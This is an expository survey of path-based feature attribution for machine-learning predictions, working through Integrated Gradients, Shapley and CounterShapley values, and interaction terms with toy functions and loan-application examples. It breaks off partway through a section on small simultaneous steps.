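# Feature attribution along the path from an input to its counterfactual

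## How a change in prediction is divided among features along a path

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, or feature, a positive or negative number for its contribution to the result. That number depends on what the input is compared with. For example, an income of 40,000 helps a loan application relative to an income of 30,000 but hurts it relative to 60,000. Path attribution starts from a reference input, turns it step by step into another input, and at every step divides the change in the model's output among the features that changed.

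Suppose a bank uses a model that takes the entries on a loan application (income, debt, years in the current job) and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5. The model is a function f, and the entries are its features. One application scores 0.35, and the same application with 6,000 more income and 4,000 less debt would score 0.60. The second application is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different answer. The two changes together would have been enough to get the loan, but the counterfactual doesn't show how much of the 0.25 increase came from each. Path attribution is one of several ways to divide the increase between income and debt.

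The gradient of f at an input gives the slope for each feature, which is how fast the score rises per unit of that feature while the others stay fixed. If the slope for income is 0.01 per thousand on the rejected form and stays constant, 6,000 more income accounts for a rise of 0.06 in the score. But the slopes may all change with even small changes in income and debt, so an accurate attribution must also use the slopes at the forms between the rejected one and its counterfactual.

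The reference input is called the baseline. It can be a counterfactual, but for images it has usually been a plain black picture. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by imagining the cause absent and comparing outcomes. Reversing the path changes only the sign of each feature's credit. The credits sum to +0.25 from the rejected form to the accepted one, and to −0.25 in the other direction.

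### The path integral and completeness

Let γ(t) be the input at position t on the path, with t running from 0 to 1, so that γ(0) and γ(1) are the two endpoints. Over a very short stretch, feature i moves a little, and the score changes on its account by the slope times the movement. Adding this up over the whole path gives the feature's attribution:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score in feature i, and γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i moves. A computer replaces the integral by a sum over m steps:

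φᵢ ≈ Σₖ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(k/m)) · [γᵢ(k/m) − γᵢ((k−1)/m)], for k = 1, …, m

The attributions sum to exactly the score difference between the endpoints, a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(t) = f(γ(t)) be the score at position t on the path. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t), and each term is the integrand of the corresponding φᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 therefore gives the sum of the φᵢ, which equals g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give this argument for a straight line and note that it holds for any path with the same endpoints.

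The slopes must exist along almost all of the path. Many neural networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, so the score has kinks where slopes may not exist. A path usually crosses kinks at isolated points, which do not affect an integral, but it can also run along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of f = max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Neither slope exists at any point of this path, so the attributions are undefined. Software that returns numbers in such a case is applying a convention for ties.

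Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the score difference and adding steps if the gap is large. Their rule of thumb is to judge the gap by its size relative to the output.

### Integrated Gradients

The simplest path is a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Every feature then moves at a constant rate, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and that factor comes out of the integral:

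IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

This is Integrated Gradients (IG). Economists already had the formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule, which divides the cost of a joint project among its users.

Integrating gradients along a path first appeared in deep learning in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), which investigated why gradients so often highlight the wrong pixels. Its example is a photograph that an image classifier labels "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blackening those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so those pixels had not been supporting the prediction. The paper attributes the problem to saturation. The researchers scaled the brightness of thirty images by factors between 0 and 1. As brightness increased, the score flattened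 out for every image, and for most of them it did so at a factor of only 0.2. At full brightness, even an important pixel therefore has a gradient near zero. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = 1 − e^(−5x). Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises f by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Integrating the slope over the path recovers the whole increase.

The 2016 paper calls the dimmed images "counterfactuals", but the word has since narrowed to mean an input that gets a different prediction from the original. The classifier usually still labels a camera at half brightness as a camera, so it is better to call the dimmed images intermediate inputs and keep "counterfactual" for an endpoint.

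### One function, four answers

A small example shows how much the division depends on the path. Let x₁ be how far income has moved from its value in the rejected form (0) towards its value in the accepted one (1), let x₂ be the same for debt, and take the toy score f = x₁x₂². The score is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so the total change to divide between the two features is 1. The slope of f is x₂² with respect to x₁ and 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₂.

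On the diagonal both features equal t, and the integrals are ∫t² dt = 1/3 and ∫2t² dt = 2/3. If x₁ moves first, x₂ is still 0, so the slope with respect to x₁ is 0 throughout the move and x₁ gets no credit. x₂ then moves with x₁ already at 1 and gets all the credit. If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets all the credit. When features move one at a time, a feature's credit is the score after its move minus the score before, so no slopes are needed. Averaging that credit over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

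| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (IG) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four rows are complete. The Shapley value splits the change evenly, even though the function treats the two features differently, because one-at-a-time routes start and stop only at corners of the square. There x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₂² equals x₂ and the exponent makes no difference. The exponent does affect the split along the diagonal, which goes through the interior.

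Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a similar case in 2017. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley value gives half to each. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", but they objected more firmly to the Shapley value on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. Each sampled order requires 10,000 runs of the network, and many of the mixtures along the way are unlike anything in the training data. IG needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

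Those step counts affect accuracy. With ten steps, the sum given earlier assigns the two features 0.385 and 0.77 along the diagonal, a total of 1.155, which is 15 per cent too high. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step brings the total down to 1.005 with almost no extra computation.

### What the separate steps add

If we split the diagonal at its midpoint, the first half contributes 1/24 to x₁ and 1/12 to x₂, and the second half contributes 7/24 and 7/12. The halves sum to the same 1/3 and 2/3 as before, but seven-eighths of the gain arises in the second half. An applicant who gets halfway on both income and debt therefore has an eighth of the improvement, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

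A feature's total attribution can be zero because its contributions along the path cancel. For example, if a model has a single feature x and its score is 4x(1 − x), then as x moves from 0 to 1, the first half of the path contributes +1 and the second half −1. The total is 0, the same as for a feature that the model ignores.

Sturmfels and colleagues plot the running total of the attributions against position on the path, and for their image classifier nearly all of it accumulates close to the black end. In the 2016 paper's camera example, the pixels on the camera have the largest gradients when the image is dim, and the gradients in the region above it grow only as the image brightens. "Gradients of Counterfactuals" speculates that the network first recognises distinctive features and then fine-tunes its prediction with weaker patterns. This seems doubtful, because each position on the path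 is a brightness level and the network runs in full at every level, so the order in which features become important along the path is no evidence about the order in which the network processes them.

Once the steps are separate, they can be weighted. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes averaging IG over baselines drawn from the path itself, to reduce the noise caused by volatile gradients. Each baseline keeps only the steps that come after it, so if the draws are uniform, a step at position t gets weight t, and late steps count more than early ones. For x₁x₂², the credits become 1/4 and 1/2. Their sum is 3/4, which is the final score minus the average score along the path. This is a sensible quantity, but it differs from the full change in prediction, which is 1.

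Travelling a straight line at uneven speed leaves every feature's total unchanged, but it can change the input reached at t = 1/2, and so which part of the line counts as the "first half". A step's contributions can therefore be interpreted only if the inputs where the step begins and ends are also given.

### When the route matters

All paths give the same attributions when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature: f = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, as in a scorecard that awards points for income and points for debt. The slope in feature i then depends only on feature i, so its integral along any path is gᵢ at the end minus gᵢ at the start. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, use this to explain all disagreement between paths. With the endpoints fixed, changing the path can only move credit between features, and only where features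 interact, meaning that the slope in one feature depends on the value of another.

With two features, the transfer equals the integral of the interaction over the area between the two routes. For x₁x₂², the interaction is 2x₂ (the rate at which the slope in x₁ changes with x₂). Its integral over the triangle below the diagonal is 1/3, which is the amount x₁ loses when the route changes from the diagonal to "x₁ first". The integral over the triangle above the diagonal is 2/3, which x₁ gains when the route changes from the diagonal to "x₂ first".

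Whether a model is additive can depend on the choice of score. Logistic regression, a standard model for credit decisions, is additive in its log-odds but not in its probability. For the same two forms, each feature's share of the change in log-odds is the same along every path, but its share of the change in probability can vary, so an analyst who explains the probability has to choose a path and justify the choice.

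A feature with the same value in the input and the counterfactual, such as years in the job on the two loan forms, gets zero attribution on a straight line because it never changes along the path. The same holds on any path where each feature moves in only one direction between its end values. On a path where features can reverse direction, such a feature can receive attribution. Take x₁x₂² again, now from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so that x₁ has the same value at both ends. The straight line attributes the whole increase of 1 to x₂. Another path goes round the other three sides of the square. It lowers x₁ to 0 while x₂ is 0, raises x₂ to 1 while x₁ is 0, then returns x₁ to 1. The prediction changes only in the last step, when it rises by 1, so x₁ gets all the attribution. The effects of lowering and raising x₁ do not cancel because x₂ changed in between. Kavak and Wachinger note that paths from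 generative image models can behave in this way.

The zero-credit rule is criticized mostly because of poorly chosen baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient whose blood sugar is 0 and a baseline of all zeros. Blood sugar then gets zero attribution, although the reading would be fatal. Black pixels also get zero attribution when the baseline is a black image. The rule seems much more reasonable when the baseline is a counterfactual, since whatever the two inputs share cannot account for the difference between them. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) builds on this for medical images. If the counterfactual differs from the scan only in the diseased regions, IG gives zero attribution everywhere else. This approach depends on the counterfactual being right.

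### Three choices behind every attribution

Specifying a path attribution means choosing which number to explain, what receives the credit, and which path to take. Published methods differ in all three choices, often with little comment.

The number whose change is divided among the features is usually a class probability or the raw score from which the network computes it, but any differentiable number works. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, discuss an object detector that returns box coordinates as well as class scores, and they insist on a separate explanation for each output. The number can also be the activity of a single neuron or the distance between a model's internal states on two inputs. Completeness holds only for the number chosen.

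Credit can go to internal activations instead of inputs. Conductance, a method that Sarpong and Commey review, moves the input along a straight line and assigns credit to the neurons of a hidden layer. Each neuron gets the integral of the output's slope with respect to that neuron's activation times the rate at which the activation changes, and the credits in a layer again sum to the score difference. When the input moves in a straight line, the activations generally trace a curve, so a neuron with equal activation at both ends can still receive credit. Cui and Fan also allow credit to go to the features of any layer, and they regard the differing results as equally valid descriptions of different stages of processing.

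Researchers agree least about which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim by adding a condition. Among paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line both respects symmetry and gives credits that do not depend on the units of measurement. These requirements are reasonable, but they concern mathematical tidiness. In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) object that people choose a path because of a uniqueness result unrelated to their problem. They suggest using the most probable sequence of changes from one input to the other, and observe that a straight line in effect assumes that changes in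 all directions are equally likely. This assumption fails for a loan applicant, who can reduce a debt in an afternoon but can seldom raise their income that quickly. Once the path is fixed, however, only one division of credit provably satisfies a short list of axioms.

### Stability, faithfulness and the tests for them

An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone alters the random seed, the counterfactual, the path or the number of steps. Geiger and colleagues prove that the distance between the IG attributions from a baseline b and those from an ideal counterfactual c is at most a constant times the distance between b and c. The constant depends on the model and grows with the distance from the input to c. Moving the baseline closer to c lowers this limit on the error, but a closer baseline might still do worse in a particular case. Stability alone is also easy to achieve.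 Sarpong and Commey recall a finding that guided backpropagation, an older method for images, produces much the same maps after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, so its maps are very stable but explain nothing about the network.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts what happens to the model when the named features change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for it. The attributions must predict the effect of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs like those the model was trained on. An input that fails the second condition, such as a half-blended image, is off-distribution, and the model's response to it may reveal little about ordinary cases. Neither condition covers the model's response to small changes near the input, and a path attribution is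 much less informative about that response than one might expect.

Even exactly computed credits cannot be perfectly faithful to the toy score. Starting from (1, 1), the score falls by 1 whether x₁, x₂ or both are reset to 0. No pair of credits can match all three results, because each credit would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. The sum of squared errors over the three interventions is 5/9 for IG, 1/2 for the Shapley value, and 1 for either one-at-a-time route. The lowest possible error is 1/3, reached when both credits are 2/3, but these credits are not complete because they sum to 4/3 instead of 1.

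The usual tests of faithfulness for images are the deletion and insertion tests, which come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, most important first, and tracks the classifier's score. A good attribution makes the score fall steeply, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good attribution makes the score rise steeply. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), a deletion area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross means roughly that 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognising the bird. When the baseline is a counterfactual, "removing" a feature can mean giving it the counterfactual's value.

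The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the features, so attributions of very different sizes can get the same result. For x₁x₂², all four rows of the table come out equal, because deleting either feature lowers the score to 0 and inserting either one alone leaves it at 0.

The more common complaint is that the tests use off-distribution inputs, and it predates the tests' present form. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues took 150 images and blackened the top 5,000 pixels in each, about a tenth of the image, a hundred at a time. The score fell further when they ranked the pixels by IG than when they ranked them by the plain gradient. They cautioned that such images are unnatural, and that the score may drop only because the network was never trained on anything like them. High scores can also mislead, since *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that black inputs with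 no content can produce high confidence.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists the main repairs. ROAR also deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retrains the model, so that its training data includes such deletions. Retraining takes a lot of compute and replaces the model being explained with a new one. ROAD fills the deleted region with plausible pixels instead of retraining the model, because the region's outline can itself reveal the class.

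Cui and Fan propose dropping removal tests and judging an attribution by the error between its result and its target. If the target is the score difference, this test is the same as completeness, and every path method passes it given enough steps. For a score difference of 1, the credits (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have an error of zero, even though they credit different features.

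## Loan applications changed one feature at a time

Credit data is tabular, and many of its columns, such as home ownership, have no intermediate values. The models that score it are often ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so the gradients that IG integrates are zero almost everywhere. Path methods for tabular data therefore usually switch one feature at a time from its old value to its new one, though *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides each feature's change into small steps.

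Banks already compare their own forecasts this way. In the conventional "walk" that *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes, an analyst replaces the inputs of one forecast with those of another, one by one, and the amount attributed to each input again depends on the order. Three changes can be made in 6 orders, and seven in 5,040. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactual explanations with the "principal reason" explanations that U.S. law has long required. A lender that took its reasons from an attribution would presumably list the features with the largest amounts, so the order could affect which reasons a rejected applicant is given.

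### The greedy path and the average over orders

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, start from a counterfactual that some other program has found and divide the score change among its K changed features. They do this in two ways. The greedy method tries each remaining change on the current form, keeps the one that gives the highest score, credits that feature with the difference, and repeats until it has made every change. The other method, CounterShapley, scores every combination of changes and computes each feature's Shapley value:

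φᵢ = Σ_V [ |V|! (K − |V| − 1)! / K! ] · [f(V ∪ {i}) − f(V)]

Here V runs over all sets of changes that leave out feature i, and f(V) is the score after making the changes in V. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in V come before the change to feature i.

Take an invented application that scores 0.30 with a lender whose threshold is 0.50. The counterfactual has a higher income, less debt and more savings, and it scores 0.66. The eight possible forms have these invented scores:

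| Changes made | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.36 |
| Debt | 0.34 |
| Savings | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.42 |
| Income and savings | 0.40 |
| Debt and savings | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.66 |

The greedy path changes income first (0.36 beats 0.34 and 0.30), then debt (0.42 beats 0.40), then savings. The credits for this order and the other five are:

| Order | Income | Debt | Savings |
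|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, savings (greedy) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Income, savings, debt | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Debt, income, savings | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Debt, savings, income | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Savings, income, debt | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Savings, debt, income | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Average (CounterShapley) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The greedy method gives savings two-thirds of the gain, while CounterShapley gives debt the most credit and savings no more than income. Extra savings do nothing for this applicant until something else has changed, so the greedy method changes savings last, when they add the most. When features reinforce each other, the greedy method can easily give the most credit to the change that looked least useful at the start.

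Meulemeester and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a loan application in which age, salary, sex and place of residence all change. The greedy path changes sex first, which gives a modest gain, and salary gets the most credit because it comes after sex and residence. Under CounterShapley, sex accounts for 40.6 per cent of the total and salary for only 23.2 per cent.

A small change in score can also change the greedy order when two features are nearly tied. If lowering debt alone gave a score of 0.37 instead of 0.34, the greedy path in the invented example would change debt first, then savings, then income. The credit for savings would fall from 0.24 to 0.11, and the credit for income would rise from 0.06 to 0.18, making it the largest. The same adjustment moves no CounterShapley value by more than 0.01, because those values are averaged over orders.

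CounterShapley takes more computation than the greedy method. For K changed features, the greedy method needs about K²/2 scores and CounterShapley needs 2ᴷ, so for ten changes they need 55 and 1,024. Many programs that search for counterfactuals try to change few features, so CounterShapley is often still practical. When the score is additive, the two methods agree and the greedy method is enough.

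Meulemeester and colleagues compared CounterShapley with two popular attribution methods. SHAP computes Shapley values relative to a background dataset, usually the training data, and LIME fits a simple linear model around the input. One test used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on synthetic data with three informative and three random features. CounterShapley gave the informative features non-zero credit in 84, 36 and 31 per cent of explanations, and the random ones in 3 to 7 per cent. SHAP and LIME gave every feature some credit in every explanation. Most of this difference is due to NICE, the program that supplied the counterfactuals, because a feature that NICE leaves unchanged cannot get credit. Meulemeester and colleagues say that the comparisons do not measure quality, because there is no consensus on what a correct explanation would be.

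The individual cases are more informative. A random forest trained on Taiwanese company data from 1999 to 2009 classed a firm as healthy, but the firm went bankrupt. Slower asset growth received over half of the credit for changing the forest's classification to bankrupt in the counterfactual. The other two changes were a higher profit margin and a higher net value per share, which are odd reasons to expect a bankruptcy. They might reflect unsustainable speculative gains or a spurious pattern in the forest, and we can't tell which from the credits.

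In a wine-quality example, one feature had negative credit, meaning that on average its change lowered the score for the new class. But the changes to the other features did not flip the prediction without it. A list of the features with the most credit would have left that feature out.

### Paths with no chosen endpoint

*Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPATH, which also changes features in sequence but explains a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. CPATH draws up to k features in random order. It shuffles the first feature's column, so that each row gets the value of some other row, and counts the rows whose predicted class has changed. Leaving that column shuffled, it does the same with the second feature, and so on. Once the share of changed predictions passes a threshold, CPATH stops and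 stores the features it has shuffled so far as a "counterfactual path". In another version, it stops at random, with a probability equal to that share.

The path ends at a shuffled table in which some rows have changed class and others haven't. No one picks a counterfactual beforehand, and the path may not reach one for a given applicant. Completeness does not apply because there is no single score difference to divide among the features.

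To turn the stored paths into importances, CPATH fills a transition matrix T with one row and one column per feature. A path of length l adds k − l + 1 to the entry for each pair of consecutive features, so short paths count for more. With k = 4, a path from glucose to body mass adds 3 to one entry, while a path through four features adds 1 to each of three entries. The importance of feature j is its share of all arrivals:

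Imp(j) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ / Σᵢ,ₘ Tᵢₘ

The formula gives a feature no credit for being first on a path. Read literally, it also gives no credit when a feature changes enough predictions on its own, because the path ends after one step and has no pair of features to add to the matrix. Pfeifer and colleagues also offer a version that treats the matrix as a random walk and measures the long-run share of time spent at each feature. This version has the same problem because it starts from the same matrix.

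CPATH was tested on synthetic data with two relevant features plus noise, and its importances were compared with the random forest's own measure, which reflects how well each feature's splits separate the classes. In the two tests with conditionally dependent features, the average correlation with that measure was 0.94 both times for CPATH, against 0.90 and 0.84 for SHAP. But permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and uses no paths, reached 0.95 and 0.94. The paths therefore seem not to have improved the ranking, although CPATH has the practical advantage of not needing the true labels.

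Correlated features made the task harder for every method. CPATH found 96 per cent of the relevant features when there were two noise features, but 67 per cent when there were ten. When the relevant features were independent, its detection rate fell only from 100 to 90 per cent. Pfeifer and colleagues conclude that SHAP suits correlated data better, but in their table CPATH has a higher detection rate than SHAP at four of the five noise levels. The forest's own measure fell from 99.5 to 64.5 per cent, so much of the decline probably comes from what the forest learned from correlated columns, which no explainer could correct.

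On real data, the paths suggest which combinations of features to examine more closely. In a diabetes dataset, shuffling glucose first changed over 20 per cent of predictions on average, and following a path through family history, glucose, body mass and age changed over 40 per cent.

A breast-cancer application is less convincing. It covered 981 patients and 8,469 genes, and drew 10,000 paths of up to ten genes along a network of known protein interactions. Only 118 paths changed enough predictions to be stored, so most genes can't have appeared in any of them. The three top-ranked genes included LAT, which on its own had an AUC of 0.49 for separating the two patient groups, where 0.5 is chance. LAT may matter together with its neighbours in the network, which as a group reached 0.78, but a ranking from so few paths could also be noise.

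### Many counterfactuals for one applicant

A rejected applicant usually has several ways to qualify, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggested that a diverse set of counterfactuals may help more than the closest one. Different search programs can also return different counterfactuals for the same applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten such programs on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that such differences are especially likely when the programs optimise different measures of quality. Averaging over the orders in which features are changed doesn't remove these differences, because every order ends at whichever counterfactual the program chose.

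Counterfactual SHAP also averages over endpoints. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) replace SHAP's usual background dataset with a set of counterfactuals for the applicant. The result equals the average of the CounterShapley values over that set, with the sign reversed because SHAP measures the change towards the applicant's form. In their experiments, the set was the 100 most similar people in the training data who got the other decision. For each feature, they also report a direction, up or down, depending on whether the average counterfactual has a higher or lower value than the applicant.

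Averaging attributions over several counterfactuals can give credit to more features than an applicant needs to change. If half the counterfactuals raise income and the other half cut debt, both features get credit, although either change alone would be enough.

To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who change their top few features in the suggested directions, in random proportions, until the decision flips. They measured the size of each change as the total shift in percentiles, so going from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income counts as 0.2. On data about home-equity loans, Lending Club loans and wine quality, Counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes more often than SHAP did with any of three standard backgrounds. Part of this advantage may have come from the directions rather than the credits, because Counterfactual SHAP had directions fitted to each applicant,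 while the standard versions used one direction per feature for everybody.

A simpler way to use many counterfactuals is to count how often each feature changes across them. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* that this count can equal Counterfactual SHAP. The two are equal if the Shapley values explain the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, each changed feature counts as 1/c instead of 1 in a counterfactual with c changes, and every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing any of its changes brings back the original decision.

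If the decision flips only when all c changes are in place, the last change in any order gets all the credit. Each feature comes last in 1/c of the orders, so its average credit is 1/c. The invented loan example meets the sparsity condition because no form with fewer than three changes reaches 0.50. Income, debt and savings therefore each get 1/3 for the lender's decision, and debt loses the lead it had under the score.

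Counting can be badly misleading when a counterfactual contains unnecessary changes. In a toy case from the paper, the original decision stands as long as x₁ is present with either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄. The counterfactual removes all four, along with x₅, which has no effect on the decision. The normalised count still gives each of the five features 1/5, whereas the Shapley values for x₁ to x₅ are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

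The same paper has the best figures on how much the choice of counterfactual matters. It compares feature rankings for 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the neighbours with maximally sparse counterfactuals gave correlations between the old and new rankings of 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley methods and 0.03 to 0.77 for the counting methods. Explaining the decision instead of the score changed the Shapley rankings much less, with correlations of about 0.89 or higher. Although the Shapley rankings differed, they performed about equally well on most of the paper's quality tests, so the tests give little help in choosing between them.

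### Applications that could not exist

Changing features one at a time can produce impossible applications. If a table has columns for income, debt and the ratio of the two, changing income alone makes the ratio wrong. Meulemeester and colleagues criticize SHAP for a similar problem, since it can score a person who is both married and single. CounterShapley mixes values from only the original application and its counterfactual, but it can still break a link between columns whose values differ between the two.

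*RelShap* (2026) measured the effect by introducing increasingly strong invalid perturbations, of a kind that never occurs in the training or test data. On German Credit, a standard set of loan records, the credits and rankings from all the competing methods shifted as the perturbations grew stronger. RelShap's results stayed the same because it leaves impossible combinations out of the Shapley calculation. The shifts in the other methods show that ordinary Shapley credits depend partly on how a model treats applications that no one could submit.

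Averaging over orders gives a result that is more stable when the order changes, but it uses many more feature combinations that may be off-distribution. With seven changed features, a greedy path passes through six intermediate versions of the application, while CounterShapley uses all 126.

Starting with fewer changes reduces both problems. You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, use attribution to trim counterfactuals that another program has produced. Their method, COLA, works on a group of applicants at once:

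1. It pairs applicants with counterfactuals so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible, and it can split one applicant's match among several counterfactuals.
2. It computes Shapley values for each applicant relative to the matched counterfactuals.
3. It draws a fixed number of table entries at random, favouring those with large credits of either sign.
4. It changes only those entries to their counterfactual values.

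The "joint distribution" in the title describes how applicants are paired with counterfactuals. It does not ensure that an applicant's income and debt ratio are still plausible together after a feature is changed.

Across four datasets, COLA achieved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26 to 45 per cent of the changes. On German Credit the average fell from about seven changed features to three, and on the home-equity data from about 17 to eight. Versions with random or uniform pairing never reached the full effect, so the matching matters. However, You and colleagues measure the effect on the group by comparing the distribution of model outputs with the target distribution, and a good match between the two doesn't guarantee that each applicant gets the loan. Going from seven changes to three also cuts the number of possible orders from 5,040 to 6, so far fewer orders could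 give different attributions.

### Why a greedy order is not a plan

A greedy path shows the model's actual score for each version of the form along the way. An applicant who made only the first two changes would get exactly the score shown at that point, provided nothing else on the form had changed. The path can also expose a model that should not be in use. In an illustration by Meulemeester and colleagues, the most effective first step is to change the applicant's sex from male to female. That result is important for the lender to know, but the applicant can't act on it.

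Even when every change is feasible, the greedy order ignores how one change causes another. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, built a synthetic loan dataset in which approval depends only on income and health. Raising job skill by 1 raises income by 6, while raising daily work by 1 raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5. Their method chooses the changes and their order together, and it counts only the effort that earlier changes haven't already made unnecessary. One of its plans raises job skill by 1 and then income by 6, and the second step takes no further effort because the first causes it. A model that had learned the approval rule exactly would ignore job skill, so a greedy path through the same two changes would put income first and give job skill no credit.

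Choosing an order by causal effects also requires assumptions. Another of the plans adds 3 to health, 1 to daily work and 4 to income. The method puts health first because improving it takes 3 points of effort then, but would take 3.5 after the longer hours. This assumes that later changes leave earlier ones untouched, but in the same dataset the longer hours would lower health again by half a point. The method also requires the causal effects as input, and Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships are usually unknown in advance. A lender would have to estimate them from data or ask experts, because the credit model only maps a completed form to a score.

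## Small simultaneous steps and interactions between features

Every path in the previous section changed one feature completely before starting the next. But applicants often pay down a debt and build up savings over the same months, and a model can score the forms they would submit along the way. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Adam Belahcen and Stéphane Mussard break each feature's change into small steps and mix the steps of different features. They also separate each feature's individual effect from the effects that features have only in combination, and use the small steps to divide the combined effects among those features.

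### Interaction terms

Let x⁰ be the rejected form and x¹ its counterfactual. For any set S of features, the hybrid input x^S takes the counterfactual's values for the features in S and the rejected form's values for the rest. Let V(S) = f(x^S) − f(x⁰) be the resulting change in score. The term for a set u is then

φᵤ = Σ_T (−1)^(|u| − |T|) · V(T), over all subsets T of u

For a single feature, this is the effect of changing it alone. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, and for three features the formula also takes out the pair terms. This is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. Applied to the invented loan application from the previous section, it gives:

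| Features | Term |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.06 |
| Debt | 0.04 |
| Savings | 0.00 |
| Income and debt | 0.02 |
| Income and savings | 0.04 |
| Debt and savings | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.06 |

The terms sum to the full gain of 0.36, of which 0.26 comes from interactions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that this is the only way to separate interactions that satisfies four modest axioms. Under one of these axioms, a group of features has no interaction if moving its members has no effect while all other features stay at the baseline. Fixing the endpoints therefore leaves little room to dispute the size of each term, but there is still disagreement about how to divide it among its features.

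Dividing every term equally gives the Shapley values, which here are the CounterShapley credits of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.11. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) study Shapley values for a change between two inputs, which they call "finite-change Shapley values". Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, also break the change from a rejected applicant to the counterfactual into individual and interaction parts. Belahcen and Mussard use the equal division from this line of work as their baseline, but object that it ignores how an interaction builds up between the endpoints.

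### A game played by small steps

Take the debt and savings term of 0.14, and suppose each change can also stop halfway. With income left alone, the model might return these invented scores:

| | Savings unchanged | Savings halfway | Savings complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt unchanged | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Debt halfway | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Debt complete | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

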